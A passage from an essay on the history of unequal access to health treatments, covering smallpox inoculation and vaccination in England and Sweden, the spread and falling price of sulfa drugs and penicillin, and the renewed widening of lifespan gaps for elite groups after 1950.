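Inoculation would kill some children. If it kills a share *q* of newborns and protects the rest completely, average life expectancy at birth is (1 − *q*) × 29.75 years. With one death in 200, that is 29.6 years, still a gain of three years. The gain disappears only when inoculation kills about 11 percent, or roughly one in nine. Bernoulli told the Academy that even at one death in nine, princes and fathers would have an interest in favouring the practice.

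Bernoulli's fellow mathematician Jean d'Alembert objected that parents don't think about risk in this way. They could not be sure that a child would ever catch smallpox, and might reasonably refuse to expose the child to an immediate danger for an uncertain benefit years later. The three-year gain is also an average. On Bernoulli's assumptions, at least seven in eight children would have survived smallpox anyway, so only the minority who would have died gain anything. D'Alembert also disliked reasoning from the interests of the state, which in wartime would sacrifice some lives for its own ends. The philosopher Denis Diderot called d'Alembert "a fine geometer but a very bad citizen".

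D'Alembert was right that a gain in life expectancy doesn't settle what a parent should do, because that measure distinguishes a death next week from a death in ten years only by the years lost. But his objection weakens as inoculation becomes safer. At one death in 200, inoculation shortens an average newborn's expected life by about eight weeks. At the rate English inoculators were reporting by 1767, the loss was about a day. A more lasting problem with Bernoulli's calculation is that it leaves out the people an inoculated child might infect.

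### The Suttonian method and its prices

Robert Sutton, a surgeon and apothecary in Suffolk, developed a gentler inoculation procedure between 1755 and 1763. His eldest son had fallen badly ill after a neighbour inoculated him, and Sutton may have wanted to avoid a repeat. Sutton made the smallest possible cut, used fresh smallpox matter and kept his patients cool, whereas earlier inoculators had made large incisions and kept patients warm. He replaced most of the preparation with pills, a healthy diet and fresh air.

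His son Daniel turned the method into a large business. In 1764 he stopped an outbreak at Maldon in Essex by inoculating 487 people in one day, which would have been impossible for a surgeon who had to visit every patient daily for two weeks. By 1768 the family had 62 licensed practitioners in Britain, Ireland, America, France and the Netherlands.

The table gives the surviving prices in shillings. A guinea was 21 shillings, and a farm labourer earned very roughly 7 shillings a week.

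| Year | What the price covered | Shillings per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1757 | A month's residential care in Robert Sutton's house | 63 to 147 |
| 1757 | Inoculation by Sutton for people who boarded and nursed themselves | 10.5 |
| 1767 | A shared bed in a Sutton house in Sussex | at least 84 |
| 1767 | A rival surgeon's price for inoculating 40 or more Sussex villagers | 10.5 or less |
| 1756 | Inoculation of the poor at Wotton-under-Edge, paid for by the parish | 5 |
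| 1772 | Inoculation of the poor at Shipston-on-Stour, arranged by the parish | 6 |

The Shipston price comes from Our Warwickshire's *Inoculating the Poor in Shipston-on-Stour* and the others from Bennett. Sutton's most expensive package cost 29 times as much as the parish price at Wotton. Even his cheapest residential package cost six times what he charged people who looked after themselves, so at least five-sixths of a resident's bill paid for board and nursing rather than the operation. Rich patients were mostly paying for comfort, and poorer patients could get the same protection without it.

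Wotton paid 5 shillings a head for inoculation several years before the Suttons, who often get the credit for making it cheap, announced their improved method. Shipston paid slightly more in 1772. The low price came from buying in bulk. Five shillings was still most of a labourer's weekly wage, and a family with four children would have needed almost three weeks' wages, so it mattered that the parish paid.

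The greater improvement was probably in safety. At Wotton, two of the 336 patients died, or one in 168. The London Smallpox Hospital reported one death in its first 593 inoculations. The Suttons' registers reportedly showed six deaths in 55,000 inoculations between 1760 and 1767, or about one in 9,000. The Suttons had a commercial reason to blame deaths on something else, so the true rate was probably higher. But even with ten times the recorded number of deaths, their method would have been safer than the hospital's.

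### Why villages could inoculate everyone

The spread of infection was less of a problem if a whole community was inoculated at once. In a general inoculation, a surgeon treated everyone in the parish who had not had smallpox. The patients were all infectious at the same time, and after about three weeks nobody was left to catch the disease. Parishes usually arranged this when an epidemic threatened. Ratepayers also had a financial motive, since the parish would otherwise have to support the sick and any orphans. General inoculations became fairly common in southern England and the Midlands from the late 1760s, more than 40 years after inoculation became fashionable at court.

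Inoculating only some people could start an epidemic. Shipston's parish meeting agreed to inoculate 157 of its poor, and a week later it barred outsiders from coming into the town to be inoculated. In Salisbury, doctors inoculated more than 400 people during an epidemic in 1752. As the epidemic subsided, all but one of the doctors agreed to stop, in case they set it off again.

Large towns could not treat everyone at once. London had about 675,000 people in 1750 and gained thousands of unprotected babies and migrants every year. The Smallpox Hospital inoculated several hundred people a year. When the physician John Coakley Lettsom set up a charity in the 1770s to inoculate poor Londoners in their homes, the prominent inoculator Thomas Dimsdale warned that patients would spread smallpox through crowded alleys and courtyards. The charity's dispensary closed within a few years.

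Urban parishes also had less to gain financially. *Urban inoculation and the decline of smallpox mortality in eighteenth-century cities* (Davenport, Boulton and Schwarz, 2015) examines the accounts of St Martin in the Fields, a large London parish. Of its 4,731 payments to poor people living outside the workhouse in 1726–27, only 19 mention smallpox. Most victims born in London were small children whose families nursed them at home at little cost to the parish.

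### The dispute over London's children

Historians agree that smallpox victims in large towns became younger, but disagree about whether inoculation reduced deaths there. In St Martin's, the share of smallpox burials that were of people aged ten and over fell from about 20 percent to 10 percent between 1767 and 1774. Most of these older victims were migrants from country districts where smallpox was rare.

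Razzell (2011), in a commentary on the first London study, attributes the change to inoculation in the southern countryside and in London. If inoculation increasingly protected older children and migrants, the remaining deaths would be concentrated among the very young.

Davenport and colleagues accept that inoculation in the countryside probably protected migrants, but not that it helped children born in London. They used baptism and burial records to trace families in St Martin's and estimate a child's chance of dying of smallpox before age two. Adjusted for babies sent away to nurses, this risk rose from 41 per 1,000 in 1752–66 to 54 in 1775–99, then fell to 19 in 1800–12, when vaccination was available. In Manchester, smallpox also made up a growing share of child burials until the end of the century. A doctor there wrote in 1773 that inoculation was "not much practised here".

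Davenport and colleagues have the stronger case on young children, because their deaths increased when successful inoculation should have reduced them. The researchers suspect that a more infectious strain of smallpox appeared around 1770, but this explanation is more speculative, since no samples of the virus survive from that time to test it. Alternatively, inoculated people may have been infecting others, which would mean that some families protected their own children by increasing the danger to other people's. The researchers think this unlikely because the change was so sudden, whereas inoculation spread gradually.

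Some better-off groups did benefit before 1800. London's Quakers probably took up inoculation earlier than their neighbours, and smallpox deaths fell among Quaker children of all ages in the second half of the eighteenth century. So for a few decades, the gap in smallpox deaths between Quakers and other Londoners widened. During that time, many poor villagers had protection that most poor Londoners lacked.

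China's imperial lineage also seems to have used new medical care to protect its children. Lee, Feng and Campbell (1994), in *Infant and child mortality among the Qing nobility*, studied 33,000 members of the lineage born in Beijing between 1700 and 1840. They conclude that many couples in the late eighteenth century regularly used infanticide to control the number and sex of their children, but used "innovations in paediatric care" to protect those they kept. Inoculation was probably among these innovations, since an imperially sponsored medical treatise of 1749 covered it. The study covers only the lineage, so it can't show how much better its children fared than others in Beijing. Infanticide also makes life expectancy at birth a poor measure of the care that surviving children received.

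### Vaccination in Sweden

In 1798 Jenner published evidence that cowpox, a mild disease that milkmaids caught from cows, protected people against smallpox. Vaccination with cowpox could not start a smallpox outbreak, so a doctor could safely vaccinate one child in a crowded street. Towns no longer had to choose between treating everyone and treating nobody. Davenport and colleagues found no sign that St Martin's paid for any inoculations in the eighteenth century, but by 1813 the parish was ordering that every child in its workhouse be vaccinated.

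Sweden shows how much the organisation of a treatment can matter. Its authorities allowed inoculation only in the presence of an experienced doctor, and the country had about 140 medical professionals in the 1780s. Doctors hoped to win over the rich first and have others follow, but they attracted few people apart from the upper classes and orphans. The Inoculation House in Stockholm charged nothing, but parents had to leave their children there for two or three weeks. It treated about 300 children between 1766 and 1780, including only two in 1780.

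Sweden's first vaccinations were in 1801, and the king had his daughter vaccinated the next year. Doctors lost their monopoly on vaccination almost immediately. The government told every parish to appoint a vaccinator in 1804 and required church assistants to learn the technique in 1805. Lazuka and Jensen (2025), in *Multigenerational Effects of Smallpox Vaccination*, report that more than 60 percent of vaccinators in the 1810s were church assistants or church musicians, and about 5 percent were physicians. Clergy already kept a record of everyone in the parish, so they knew which children were still unprotected.

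Many parents resisted at first. A pastor named Wallensteen spent the summer of 1802 walking between villages to persuade families, but only one child was vaccinated. Some parents hid in the forest when they saw him coming with the doctor. He finally told his congregation that vaccination was compulsory, though it did not become so until more than a decade later, and threatened to bury unvaccinated smallpox victims on the north side of the church with a notice explaining why. He reported that people obeyed after that. In another district, the pastor and the local ironworks inspector threatened to withdraw seed subsidies from families who refused.

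The law of 1816 made vaccination compulsory for children under two and fined parents who disobeyed. In the parishes Lazuka and Jensen studied, the share of children vaccinated by age two eventually levelled off at about 85 percent, and the law raised it only modestly. They think the number of vaccinators mattered more.

Both they and Bengtsson and colleagues say there were no pronounced class differences in who got vaccinated, citing a 2003 article by Martin Dribe and Paul Nystedt. But Dribe and Nystedt's earlier working paper, *Information, Trust and Diffusion of Smallpox Vaccination* (2002), found a clear difference in the early years between peasants who had enough land to live on and people who had little or none, in four parishes in southern Sweden.

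| Children born | Peasants' children vaccinated by age 10 | Landless families' children vaccinated by age 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1802–11 | 67% | 50% |
| 1812–21 | 95% | 94% |

The early gap of 17 percentage points is probably too large to be due to chance, even though the sample has only 331 children. Money can't explain much of it, because vaccination was free or nearly free. Dribe and Nystedt suggest that peasants were better at getting and using written information, or trusted the authorities more. This fits fundamental cause theory's claim that knowledge protects people even when price is no obstacle.

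But the gap had almost vanished among children born in the following decade, as the head-start view predicts. Compulsion may have helped close the gap, even if it added little to overall uptake, since a child born in 1812 was only about four when the law passed. Smallpox vaccination also spread quickly by modern standards. Measles vaccination, which Sweden introduced in 1971, took about as long to reach most children, according to Dribe and Nystedt.

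Lazuka and Jensen estimate that vaccination by age two added 11 years to a person's life, over three times the gain that Bernoulli expected from eliminating smallpox. They compared siblings and used differences in the supply of church vaccinators, which should account for many differences between families. They attribute this gain partly to vaccination strengthening resistance to other diseases.

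The true gain was probably smaller. Lazuka and Jensen left children vaccinated after the age of two out of the unvaccinated group. Because these children had to survive long enough to be vaccinated, leaving them out could make the unvaccinated seem to die younger than they did. The evidence is much clearer that vaccination reduced deaths from smallpox itself, which caused about 16 percent of deaths among Swedish children under three in the 1790s and became rare within a few decades.

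### Free and compulsory vaccination in Britain

Britain's Parliament made vaccination free for infants in 1840 and compulsory in 1853, 37 years after Sweden. Smallpox was already a minor cause of death by then, so voluntary and local efforts had brought about much of the fall in deaths.

Britain's success with inoculation may be one reason for the delay. Dribe and Nystedt suggest that vaccination spread easily in Sweden partly because there were few inoculators to displace. In Britain, many people made a living from inoculation and many families trusted it. Razzell describes a class conflict in London between doctors who supported Jenner and ordinary people who went on practising inoculation themselves. The 1840 Act gave poor families access to vaccination, which was safer, but banned the inoculation they already used.

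The 1853 Act fined parents who failed to have a child vaccinated in its first year. Opponents organised, and by 1889 there were 111 anti-vaccination societies publishing newsletters and holding protests. By then, some families' refusal to accept vaccine from the state had replaced price or supply as the main obstacle to equal protection.

Vaccination also did not protect people for life. Swedish doctors realised by the 1840s that immunity faded after 10 to 15 years, and in 1849 the army began revaccinating recruits. Germany required a second vaccination for schoolchildren in 1874, according to *Vaccination*, an early medical review. Vaccinating most infants was therefore not enough to end epidemics. *Smallpox and Vaccines in the Nineteenth Century in Sweden* dates Sweden's last major epidemics to 1874 in Stockholm and 1892–94 in Gothenburg.

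### The lag between countries

Vaccination took far longer to spread from rich countries to poor ones than from one class to another in Sweden. It had reached most Swedish children by about 1820, but *Report on Small-Pox in Calcutta, and Vaccination in Bengal* (1844), by the official in charge of vaccination there, describes smallpox epidemics in 1833–34, 1837–38 and 1843–44. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference, because Bengal had a vaccination service and its people had practised their own form of inoculation before the British arrived.

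Countries needed a steady supply of working vaccine, people to give it, and a way of finding children who had been missed. Sweden could rely on a national church with more than 2,400 parishes and detailed records, but several of its vaccine stations still struggled to keep their supplies going all year. Skold notes that making and distributing good vaccine was still a major problem when the World Health Organization (WHO) began its first eradication campaign in 1959.

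The WHO began a more intensive campaign in 1967. Its workers traced and isolated cases as well as vaccinating people, so they could stop the disease without reaching everyone. The last natural case was in 1977, 179 years after Jenner's publication and more than 80 years after the Gothenburg epidemic. By 1980 it was clear that smallpox had been eradicated, which ended the gap in smallpox deaths between rich and poor.

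Richer countries also benefited from eradication, because they had to keep protecting their people as long as smallpox survived anywhere. Sweden kept its compulsory vaccination law until 1977.

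## Sulfa drugs and penicillin

The first drugs that cured common bacterial infections spread within rich countries much faster than vaccination, which took about two decades to reach most Swedish children. In 1932, German chemists experimenting with textile dyes discovered that sulfa drugs could kill bacteria, and American pharmacies were selling them by early 1937. Oxford researchers gave penicillin, which comes from a mould, to their first patient in 1941, and Americans could buy it at a pharmacy from March 1945.

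Before these drugs, doctors could do little about most bacterial infections. *The future of antibiotics* estimates that antibiotics lowered the share of patients who died by 25 percentage points for pneumonia caught outside hospital, 60 points for infections of the brain and its membranes, and 75 points for endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining.

### How much sulfa drugs lowered death rates

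American death rates could have fallen in the 1930s for other reasons, such as better food or hospitals. To isolate the effect of sulfa drugs, Jayachandran, Lleras-Muney and Smith (2010), in *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality*, compared diseases the drugs could treat with diseases they couldn't, a method economists call difference-in-differences. General improvements should reduce deaths from both, so an extra fall in deaths from treatable diseases after 1937 is probably due to the drugs. For example, if deaths fell by 40 percent for a treatable disease and by 15 percent for similar untreatable diseases, the drugs would account for roughly 25 percentage points of the fall.

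Between 1937 and 1943, sulfa drugs reduced maternal deaths by an estimated 24 to 36 percent, pneumonia deaths by 17 to 32 percent and scarlet fever deaths by 52 to 65 percent.

The method would mislead if something else had begun reducing deaths from the same diseases at the same time. One candidate is serum therapy for pneumonia, which used antibodies from animals, but Bhalotra, Clarke and Venkataramani (2025), in *The Long Run Economic Effects of Medical Innovation*, point out that few patients received it and that it had no visible effect on national death rates. They also report that deaths from treatable diseases dropped suddenly in every state in 1937 or 1938, and it is hard to think of a cause other than the drugs.

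Sulfa drugs raised American life expectancy by 0.4 to 0.7 years. That is a lot for one family of drugs, but little compared with the roughly eight-year gap between Victorian aristocrats and commoners. Even if the whole gain had gone to the poorer half of Americans, it would have narrowed the gap between the two halves by only about 0.8 to 1.4 years.

### Whether richer states got sulfa drugs first

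There are no broad records of which patients took sulfa drugs, so Bhalotra and colleagues used state death rates to check whether some states benefited before others. They split the states into quarters by income, literacy, urbanisation, non-white share of the population, and numbers of doctors and pharmacists. The trend in pneumonia deaths shifted in 1937 in every quarter on every measure. Afterwards, states with high death rates caught up faster if they had more pharmacists and doctors, but not if they were richer or more urban.

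Pharmacists mattered because at first they could sell the drugs without a prescription. A course cost about $4, which Bhalotra and colleagues equate to 1 percent of a Black man's monthly wage in one passage and 1 percent of average Black annual income in another. Only the annual figure makes sense, since $400 a month would have been a very high wage for anyone in 1940. A course therefore cost a typical Black American three or four days' income, slightly less, relative to income, than the parish price of inoculation had been for an English farm labourer.

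The drugs can't have gone only to the rich. Pneumonia was about twice as common among infants in poor households, and infant deaths from it fell by nearly 30 percent, far too large a drop to have come from a small elite alone. But annual state averages can't show whether rich families benefited more than their poor neighbours or got the drugs a few months earlier.

### Two ways of comparing Black and white gains

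Jayachandran and colleagues conclude that sulfa drugs benefited white Americans more than Black Americans, whereas Bhalotra and colleagues find that pneumonia deaths fell more among Black Americans. They disagree mainly because Jayachandran and colleagues compared percentage declines, while Bhalotra and colleagues compared the number of deaths avoided per head.

Black Americans had a higher death rate from pneumonia than white Americans before 1937, so an equal percentage decline would have prevented more deaths per person among them while leaving the ratio of Black to white death rates unchanged. This seems to be what happened, since Bhalotra and colleagues report that the 2010 study found no racial difference in the percentage decline for pneumonia.

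For the other treatable diseases, the percentage decline was smaller among Black Americans. Worse access to doctors and hospitals is a plausible reason, because some of these diseases, such as infections after childbirth, were harder to treat with just a visit to the pharmacist. The slower gains were limited to some diseases and don't mean that the drugs failed to reach Black patients.

### What healthier infants gained as adults

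Bhalotra and colleagues also asked what happened to people who were infants when the drugs arrived. Pneumonia was then an exhausting illness that kept the average child patient unwell for 39 days, at an age when the brain and body were growing quickly. The researchers used the 1980, 1990 and 2000 censuses to study people born between 1930 and 1943. States with the most pneumonia before 1937 had the most to gain from a treatment. If the drugs improved adult lives, people born after 1937 should have done better than people born earlier, and the difference should have been larger in those states than in states with little pneumonia.

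The results fit this prediction. A fall in pneumonia deaths from 119 to 90 per 100,000, the difference between a state with a fairly high rate and one with a fairly low rate, was associated with 0.06 more years of schooling and 1.4 percent more family income. These averages are small because they include the many children who never caught pneumonia. If 15 in 100 children caught it each year, the gain for each treated child would be about 0.37 years of schooling and 9 percent of family income. That infection rate comes from poor countries today, so the gains per treated child are only rough estimates.

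Black men's gains depended heavily on where they were born. The table shows the estimated effect of the same fall in pneumonia deaths on Black men from two groups of states. Bhalotra and colleagues used the share of the population enslaved in 1860 as an indicator of later discrimination.

| Birth state | Gain in family income | Gain in schooling |
|---|---|---|
| No history of slavery | 11.4% | 0.55 years |
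| Among the tenth of states with the highest enslaved share in 1860 | 3.9% | Almost none |

They found a similar pattern when they counted Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation, but no such pattern among white people. Weaker economies or worse schools for everyone in Southern states are therefore unlikely to explain the pattern. Differences in how far the drugs reduced deaths explain only about 5 to 15 percent of it. Black women had no gains in schooling or earnings on average, although those who had at most one child did benefit.

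Southern states kept poor records of Black births and deaths, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The overall pattern is more convincing, and *Shadows of the Captain of the Men of Death* (Bhalotra and Venkataramani, 2015), an earlier version of the research, had already reported it. Segregation kept many Black children who had escaped severe pneumonia out of good schools and jobs. If fundamental cause theory is right that money and education protect people from whatever diseases come next, those children were still less protected in middle age, despite near-equal access to sulfa drugs in 1937.

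### Who got penicillin during the war

Penicillin worked against many infections, but at first almost nobody could make it. Its first Oxford patient was Albert Alexander, a 43-year-old policeman with a severe infection from a scratch on his mouth. He improved remarkably within days of his first injection in February 1941, then died when the supply ran out, according to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*. *Patents in the Antibiotic Industry* (Costello, 1966) reports that the Oxford team then treated mainly children, who needed less of the drug. American researchers had enough for one patient by March 1942 and for ten more by June.

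In 1943 the US War Production Board took control of the country's entire supply of penicillin. Soldiers had priority, and HistoryNet reports that the army was getting 85 percent of American output by 1944. Chester Keefer, a Boston doctor who chaired a committee of the National Research Council, decided which civilians received the rest. He approved only cases in which other treatments had failed. When relatives begged him for the drug, he told them to have the patient's doctor send a full medical file. A newspaper reported that he decided on "a medical, not an emotional basis".

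Under Keefer's rules, money alone could not legally buy penicillin. The rules probably didn't remove every advantage, since an educated family was more likely to have read about the drug and to have a doctor willing to prepare the file. But the group with clearly privileged access was the armed forces, whose members were mostly ordinary people.

Civilian supplies then grew quickly. Limited sales to civilian hospitals began in mid-1944, and Time's *Penicillin Production* reported that the drug had gone to 1,000 more hospitals, including some in Alaska and Puerto Rico. The US government lifted all restrictions on 15 March 1945. In Britain, the public could buy penicillin on prescription from 1 June 1946.

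### How penicillin became cheap

The Oxford team had grown the mould on the surface of broth in baths, bedpans and milk churns. In July 1941 two of its members, Howard Florey and Norman Heatley, took samples to a US Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois. Researchers there found that corn-steep liquor, a by-product of making cornstarch, raised the yield tenfold. They also showed that the mould could grow throughout a deep tank if they pumped air through it, but Florey's strain produced very little penicillin in those conditions. After a worldwide search, they found the best replacement on a mouldy cantaloupe from a Peoria fruit market. Scientists elsewhere then used X-rays and ultraviolet light to create more productive mutants.

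Costello reports that making a million units of penicillin took about 210 litres of broth in the early years and half a litre by 1945. American output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945. By 1949 it was 133,229 billion, over 6,000 times the output of 1943.

Prices for most of these years come from sources close to the industry. *Certification of Antibiotics* (1956), by Welch, who ran antibiotic testing at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reports what the US Army paid. Time's *20th Century Seer* (1944) gives the range for May 1944, and the USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin* gives a price per dose for mid-1946. That dose was probably 100,000 units, because the same page's 1943 price of $20 per dose matches the price others give for 100,000 units. The 1947 price comes from Costello and the 1949 price from the American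 Chemical Society.

| Date | Price per 100,000 units | A day's treatment at 1.6 million units |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | Up to $20 | Up to $320 |
| May 1944 | $2.85 to $10 | $46 to $160 |
| Mid-1946 | $0.55 | $8.80 |
| 1947 | $0.30 | $4.80 |
| 1949 | Under $0.10 | Under $1.60 |
| Late 1955 | Under $0.02 | About $0.27 |

The last column uses a daily dose that Costello gives for injections. Some prices are from army contracts, so pharmacy customers would have paid more.

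Between 1943 and 1949 the price of penicillin fell by about 59 percent a year, to a two-hundredth of its starting level. The decline slowed from an average of about 70 percent a year in 1943–1946 to 43 percent in 1946–1949 and 26 percent in 1949–1955. Welch writes that by 1950 the glass packaging cost more than the drug.

Cheap penicillin was also reliable, whereas buyers of cheap cinchona bark had risked getting a fake. The FDA tested every batch of American penicillin from September 1943, and a 1945 law made certification compulsory. Testing cost manufacturers less than a tenth of a cent per daily dose, so poorer patients could rely on the same quality as everyone else.

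### What governments and patents did

According to the head-start argument, rich patients pay the high early price and so finance a cheaper version for everyone. Governments did most of this for penicillin. The US government funded the Peoria research, chose 21 firms from more than 175 candidates and gave them priority for building materials. The army was the main customer when the price was highest. By the time civilians could buy penicillin freely, the price had probably fallen by more than 85 percent, so there was never a period when it was legally on sale but only the rich could afford it.

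Patents did little to keep competitors out. Fleming and Florey made no money from penicillin, and Time explained that doctors generally didn't patent medicines. The Department of Agriculture patented the deep-tank method but let any qualified firm use it without paying royalties. About 20 manufacturers competed after the war.

Costello suggests that the hope of patents had slowed production earlier. Information about the deep-tank method was available to four companies by December 1941, but civilian hospitals couldn't buy penicillin until two and a half years later. In the meantime, several companies researched how to make it synthetically, because they could have patented a synthetic version. This may have contributed to the delay but is unlikely to explain all of it, since companies also had to solve serious engineering problems, such as foaming in the tanks. Merck also had a reasonable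 commercial motive for pursuing synthesis, since synthetic vitamins had recently made natural extraction obsolete and the same could have happened to penicillin.

Later antibiotics show more clearly what exclusive patents can do. Researchers at Rutgers University discovered streptomycin, which treats tuberculosis. Merck had rights to the drug, but Rutgers insisted on licensing other manufacturers, and eight firms produced it. Welch's figures imply that its value per pound fell by about 97 percent between 1946 and 1953. The makers of newer broad-spectrum antibiotics, which work against a wider range of bacteria, used patents to keep rivals out. These drugs' value per pound rose slightly between 1953 and 1954, while penicillin's fell. One year is too short to establish a trend, but in a longer history of the industry, Costello also finds much weaker price competition among the patented drugs.

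Competition in penicillin may have encouraged companies to develop these more exclusive drugs. Costello argues that falling profits on older antibiotics pushed companies to look for new ones, and two of the firms that introduced broad-spectrum antibiotics had done badly in the penicillin market. In this way, the spread of one treatment can lead to a new gap. Patients still benefited, because the new drugs treated infections that penicillin could not.

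### How long any head start lasted

If an elite got sulfa drugs first, its lead was too short to show up in annual death rates. Penicillin went on open sale in the United States three years after the first American patient was treated, and in Britain a little over five years after Alexander's treatment. An elite's lead could have been no longer than that. For much of that time there was too little penicillin to benefit any social class, since Welch thinks the American supply in 1942 would not have treated a hundred cases. A realistic limit for the United States is therefore about two years, compared with more than 40 years for inoculation in English villages and almost two centuries for oranges among London's poor.

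Sulfa drugs also made the wait for penicillin less dangerous, because they could treat some of the same infections and civilians could already buy them for a few dollars.

Antibiotics had a great advantage over most other treatments because patients needed them only briefly and factories could make them in bulk. At 1949 prices, a week of penicillin cost at most about $11. A drug at the same daily price, taken every day for 40 years, would cost over $23,000. Its price would have to fall by a further factor of about 2,000 for all 40 years to cost the same as a week of penicillin. The benefit of an antibiotic also has a natural limit, like that of a vaccine. The speed at which penicillin spread is therefore weak evidence that a lifelong treatment for ageing would spread as quickly.

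### Access in poorer countries

The lag between countries has been much longer. During the war and for some time afterwards, American firms made almost all of the world's penicillin. *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History* values American penicillin exports at about $46 million around 1950, when other countries were building their own factories. Quality rules also favoured Americans, because exported antibiotics needed an FDA certificate only if the foreign buyer asked for American standards.

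Poorer countries still lag behind richer ones in access to antibiotics, eighty years after American pharmacies began selling penicillin. Bhalotra and colleagues cite a 2022 World Health Organization estimate that only one in three children with pneumonia can get antibiotics. Pneumonia kills about 700,000 children a year, and most cases are in poorer countries.

The shortfall in necessary treatment may be smaller than estimated, because viruses cause many cases of pneumonia and antibiotics don't cure those. Bhalotra and colleagues describe the estimate once as a share of all children with pneumonia and once as a share of those who need antibiotics. Either way, a very large number of children go without a type of medicine that became cheap before their grandparents were adults.

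The reasons they give are weak supply chains to remote areas and prices that poor families can't afford, often because of patents. Patents can't explain a lack of ordinary penicillin, so for the oldest drugs the main difficulty is delivery. Vaccination can be done in yearly visits to a village, but pneumonia can kill within days, so a sick child needs a health worker who recognises it and a nearby clinic that always has the drug in stock.

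Bacteria exposed to an antibiotic can also evolve resistance to it, so a country that gets reliable supplies late may find that the drug works less well than it did for earlier users. This weakens the comparison with phones and televisions, which had improved by the time poorer people could afford them. Patients with resistant infections need other drugs, often newer and more expensive ones, and the process of spreading has to start again for those drugs.

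Newer antibiotics are also less likely to become cheap the way penicillin did. Penicillin's price fell as output grew several thousandfold, but doctors try to use new antibiotics sparingly so that bacteria don't become resistant to them too. Manufacturers therefore have fewer doses over which to spread their costs. Governments that want poor patients to have these drugs will probably have to pay for them in a way that doesn't depend on selling as many doses as possible.

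## Why gaps widened again after 1950

Antibiotics reached rich and poor within a few years of each other. If lifespan gaps came only from delays in getting such treatments, they should have kept shrinking after 1950. Instead, several elite groups began to outlive ordinary people by more than they had in 1900. New medicine is a plausible cause, but the gap also opened where care was free, and the rich were changing their habits at the same time as their treatments.

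### Politicians in 11 countries

Clarke and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on whether gaps reopen after closing. They followed 57,561 members of national parliaments for an average of 46 years each. In most countries with nineteenth-century records, politicians at first had lower mortality than the public, but by about 1900 their standardized mortality ratio (SMR) had risen to around 1, meaning that the two groups had similar mortality. In Canada and the Netherlands, politicians died at higher rates than the public for a time. British politicians still had lower mortality than the public, but by a smaller margin than before.

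The gap then reopened. The most recent SMRs are 0.45 in Italy, 0.56 in the United States, 0.82 in New Zealand and 0.84 in Switzerland. The gap in life expectancy at age 45 grew mainly after 1950 and peaked at between 4.4 years in the Netherlands and 7.8 years in the United States. It has since shrunk a little in some countries, because life expectancy has risen faster for the public than for politicians, but it is still much wider than before 1950.

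According to ThePrint, remaining life expectancy at age 45 rose by an average of 14.6 years for politicians and 10.2 years for the public over much of the twentieth century. Ordinary people therefore now live much longer than politicians did in 1900, which meets the weak test of diffusion. These gains don't meet the strong test, because the gap grew by more than four years.

Missing deaths could give politicians a false survival advantage. Clarke and colleagues relied partly on news reports, so they could have counted a forgotten politician as alive if nobody reported the death. If this were a serious problem, the SMR should fall as the follow-up gets longer and more deaths go missing. Instead, the SMR rose when the researchers extended the follow-up in steps from 10 to 60 years after election.

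The timing of the trend is harder to explain, because growing income inequality can't have started it. Clarke and colleagues report that the ratio began to move in politicians' favour before 1940 in all 11 countries, although their Italian and German records start only in the 1940s. In most of these countries, the share of income going to the very rich was falling at the time and did not start to rise until the 1980s.

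### British aristocrats and European monarchs

Rahal and colleagues found that the gap also reopened between 127,523 descendants of the British aristocracy and the public. The two groups reached equal life expectancy at about the time of the National Health Service Act of 1946, and a gap began to re-emerge in the 1980s. The researchers reported this in a conference abstract, where they didn't give the size of the new gap or specify whether it exists among adults.

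The health service probably didn't cause the equality, because it began treating patients only in 1948. By then, sulfa drugs, penicillin and falling child mortality had helped ordinary families, and both world wars had killed many aristocratic men. Politicians were already pulling ahead of the public in the 1940s, earlier than aristocrats. One possible reason is that aristocrats had lost much of their wealth and power, while members of parliament were still an elite.

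Another British study, which did not single out an elite, found a turning point in the middle of the century. Mayhew and Smith (2016), in *An investigation into inequalities in adult lifespan*, studied people in England and Wales who had reached 30. They measured the gap between the age by which the first 10 percent had died and the age that only 5 percent reached. This gap shrank by 7.7 years for men and 8.7 for women between 1879 and 1939, but by only 1.2 and 3.1 years between 1950 and 2010. Among men it was narrowest in 1993 and had widened by 1.7 years by 2009, when the longest-lived 5 percent reached 96 and the shortest-lived 10 percent died before 63.

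Mayhew and Smith attribute the widening to unhealthy lifestyles, especially among poorer men. They may be right, but their data contain only ages at death, not income or smoking. The spread in those ages also includes differences between people of the same class, so it doesn't measure how far the rich had moved ahead of the poor.

Royals seem at first to be an exception to this widening. *The Survival of the Royals* (Batinti, Costa-Font and Shandar, 2025) covers monarchs, their spouses and their siblings in 17 European countries from the seventeenth century to 2022. It concludes that royals' lead in lifespan over the public has narrowed since the late nineteenth century, but that monarchs have kept an advantage of roughly five to seven years over their relatives.

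The narrowing is mostly what one would expect from how the gap was measured. The main estimates compare the lifespans of royals who had reached 14 with the public's life expectancy at birth. If 30 percent of ordinary children died at about one and everyone else lived to 60, the royals would seem to lead by almost 18 years. That lead would disappear once the child deaths stopped, even if adults lived no longer than before.

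The monarchs' advantage has a different problem, immortal time bias, because they had to live long enough to inherit. The effect can be large. In one of Batinti and colleagues' comparisons within families, monarchs who had reached 14 lived 10 or 11 years longer than their relatives, but the advantage rose to 24 years when royals who had died as children were included. Starting at 14 removes much of the bias, and starting at 18 gave similar results, but many heirs waited decades longer to inherit. A fairer test would count each monarch's years from accession, as Clarke and colleagues counted from election. Until someone does this, the royal figures are weak evidence that power lengthens life.

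### Sweden's late gradient

Sweden has better records of ordinary people, and they show a gap opening, possibly for the first time. In the southern parishes and the port town that Bengtsson and colleagues studied, adult mortality barely differed by class between 1920 and 1949. Among people aged 30 to 59, a gradient appeared after 1950 for women and after 1970 for men. It appeared later still among older people. In 1990–2015, unskilled workers of both sexes had death rates about 55 percent higher than those of senior managers and professionals.

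Between 1813 and 1864, unskilled men had 63 percent higher mortality than the slightly better-off workers above them, probably because bad harvests left them short of food. The highest class also seems to have had somewhat higher mortality than those workers, although this difference could be due to chance. This earlier pattern was not the usual gradient, in which mortality falls with each step up in class.

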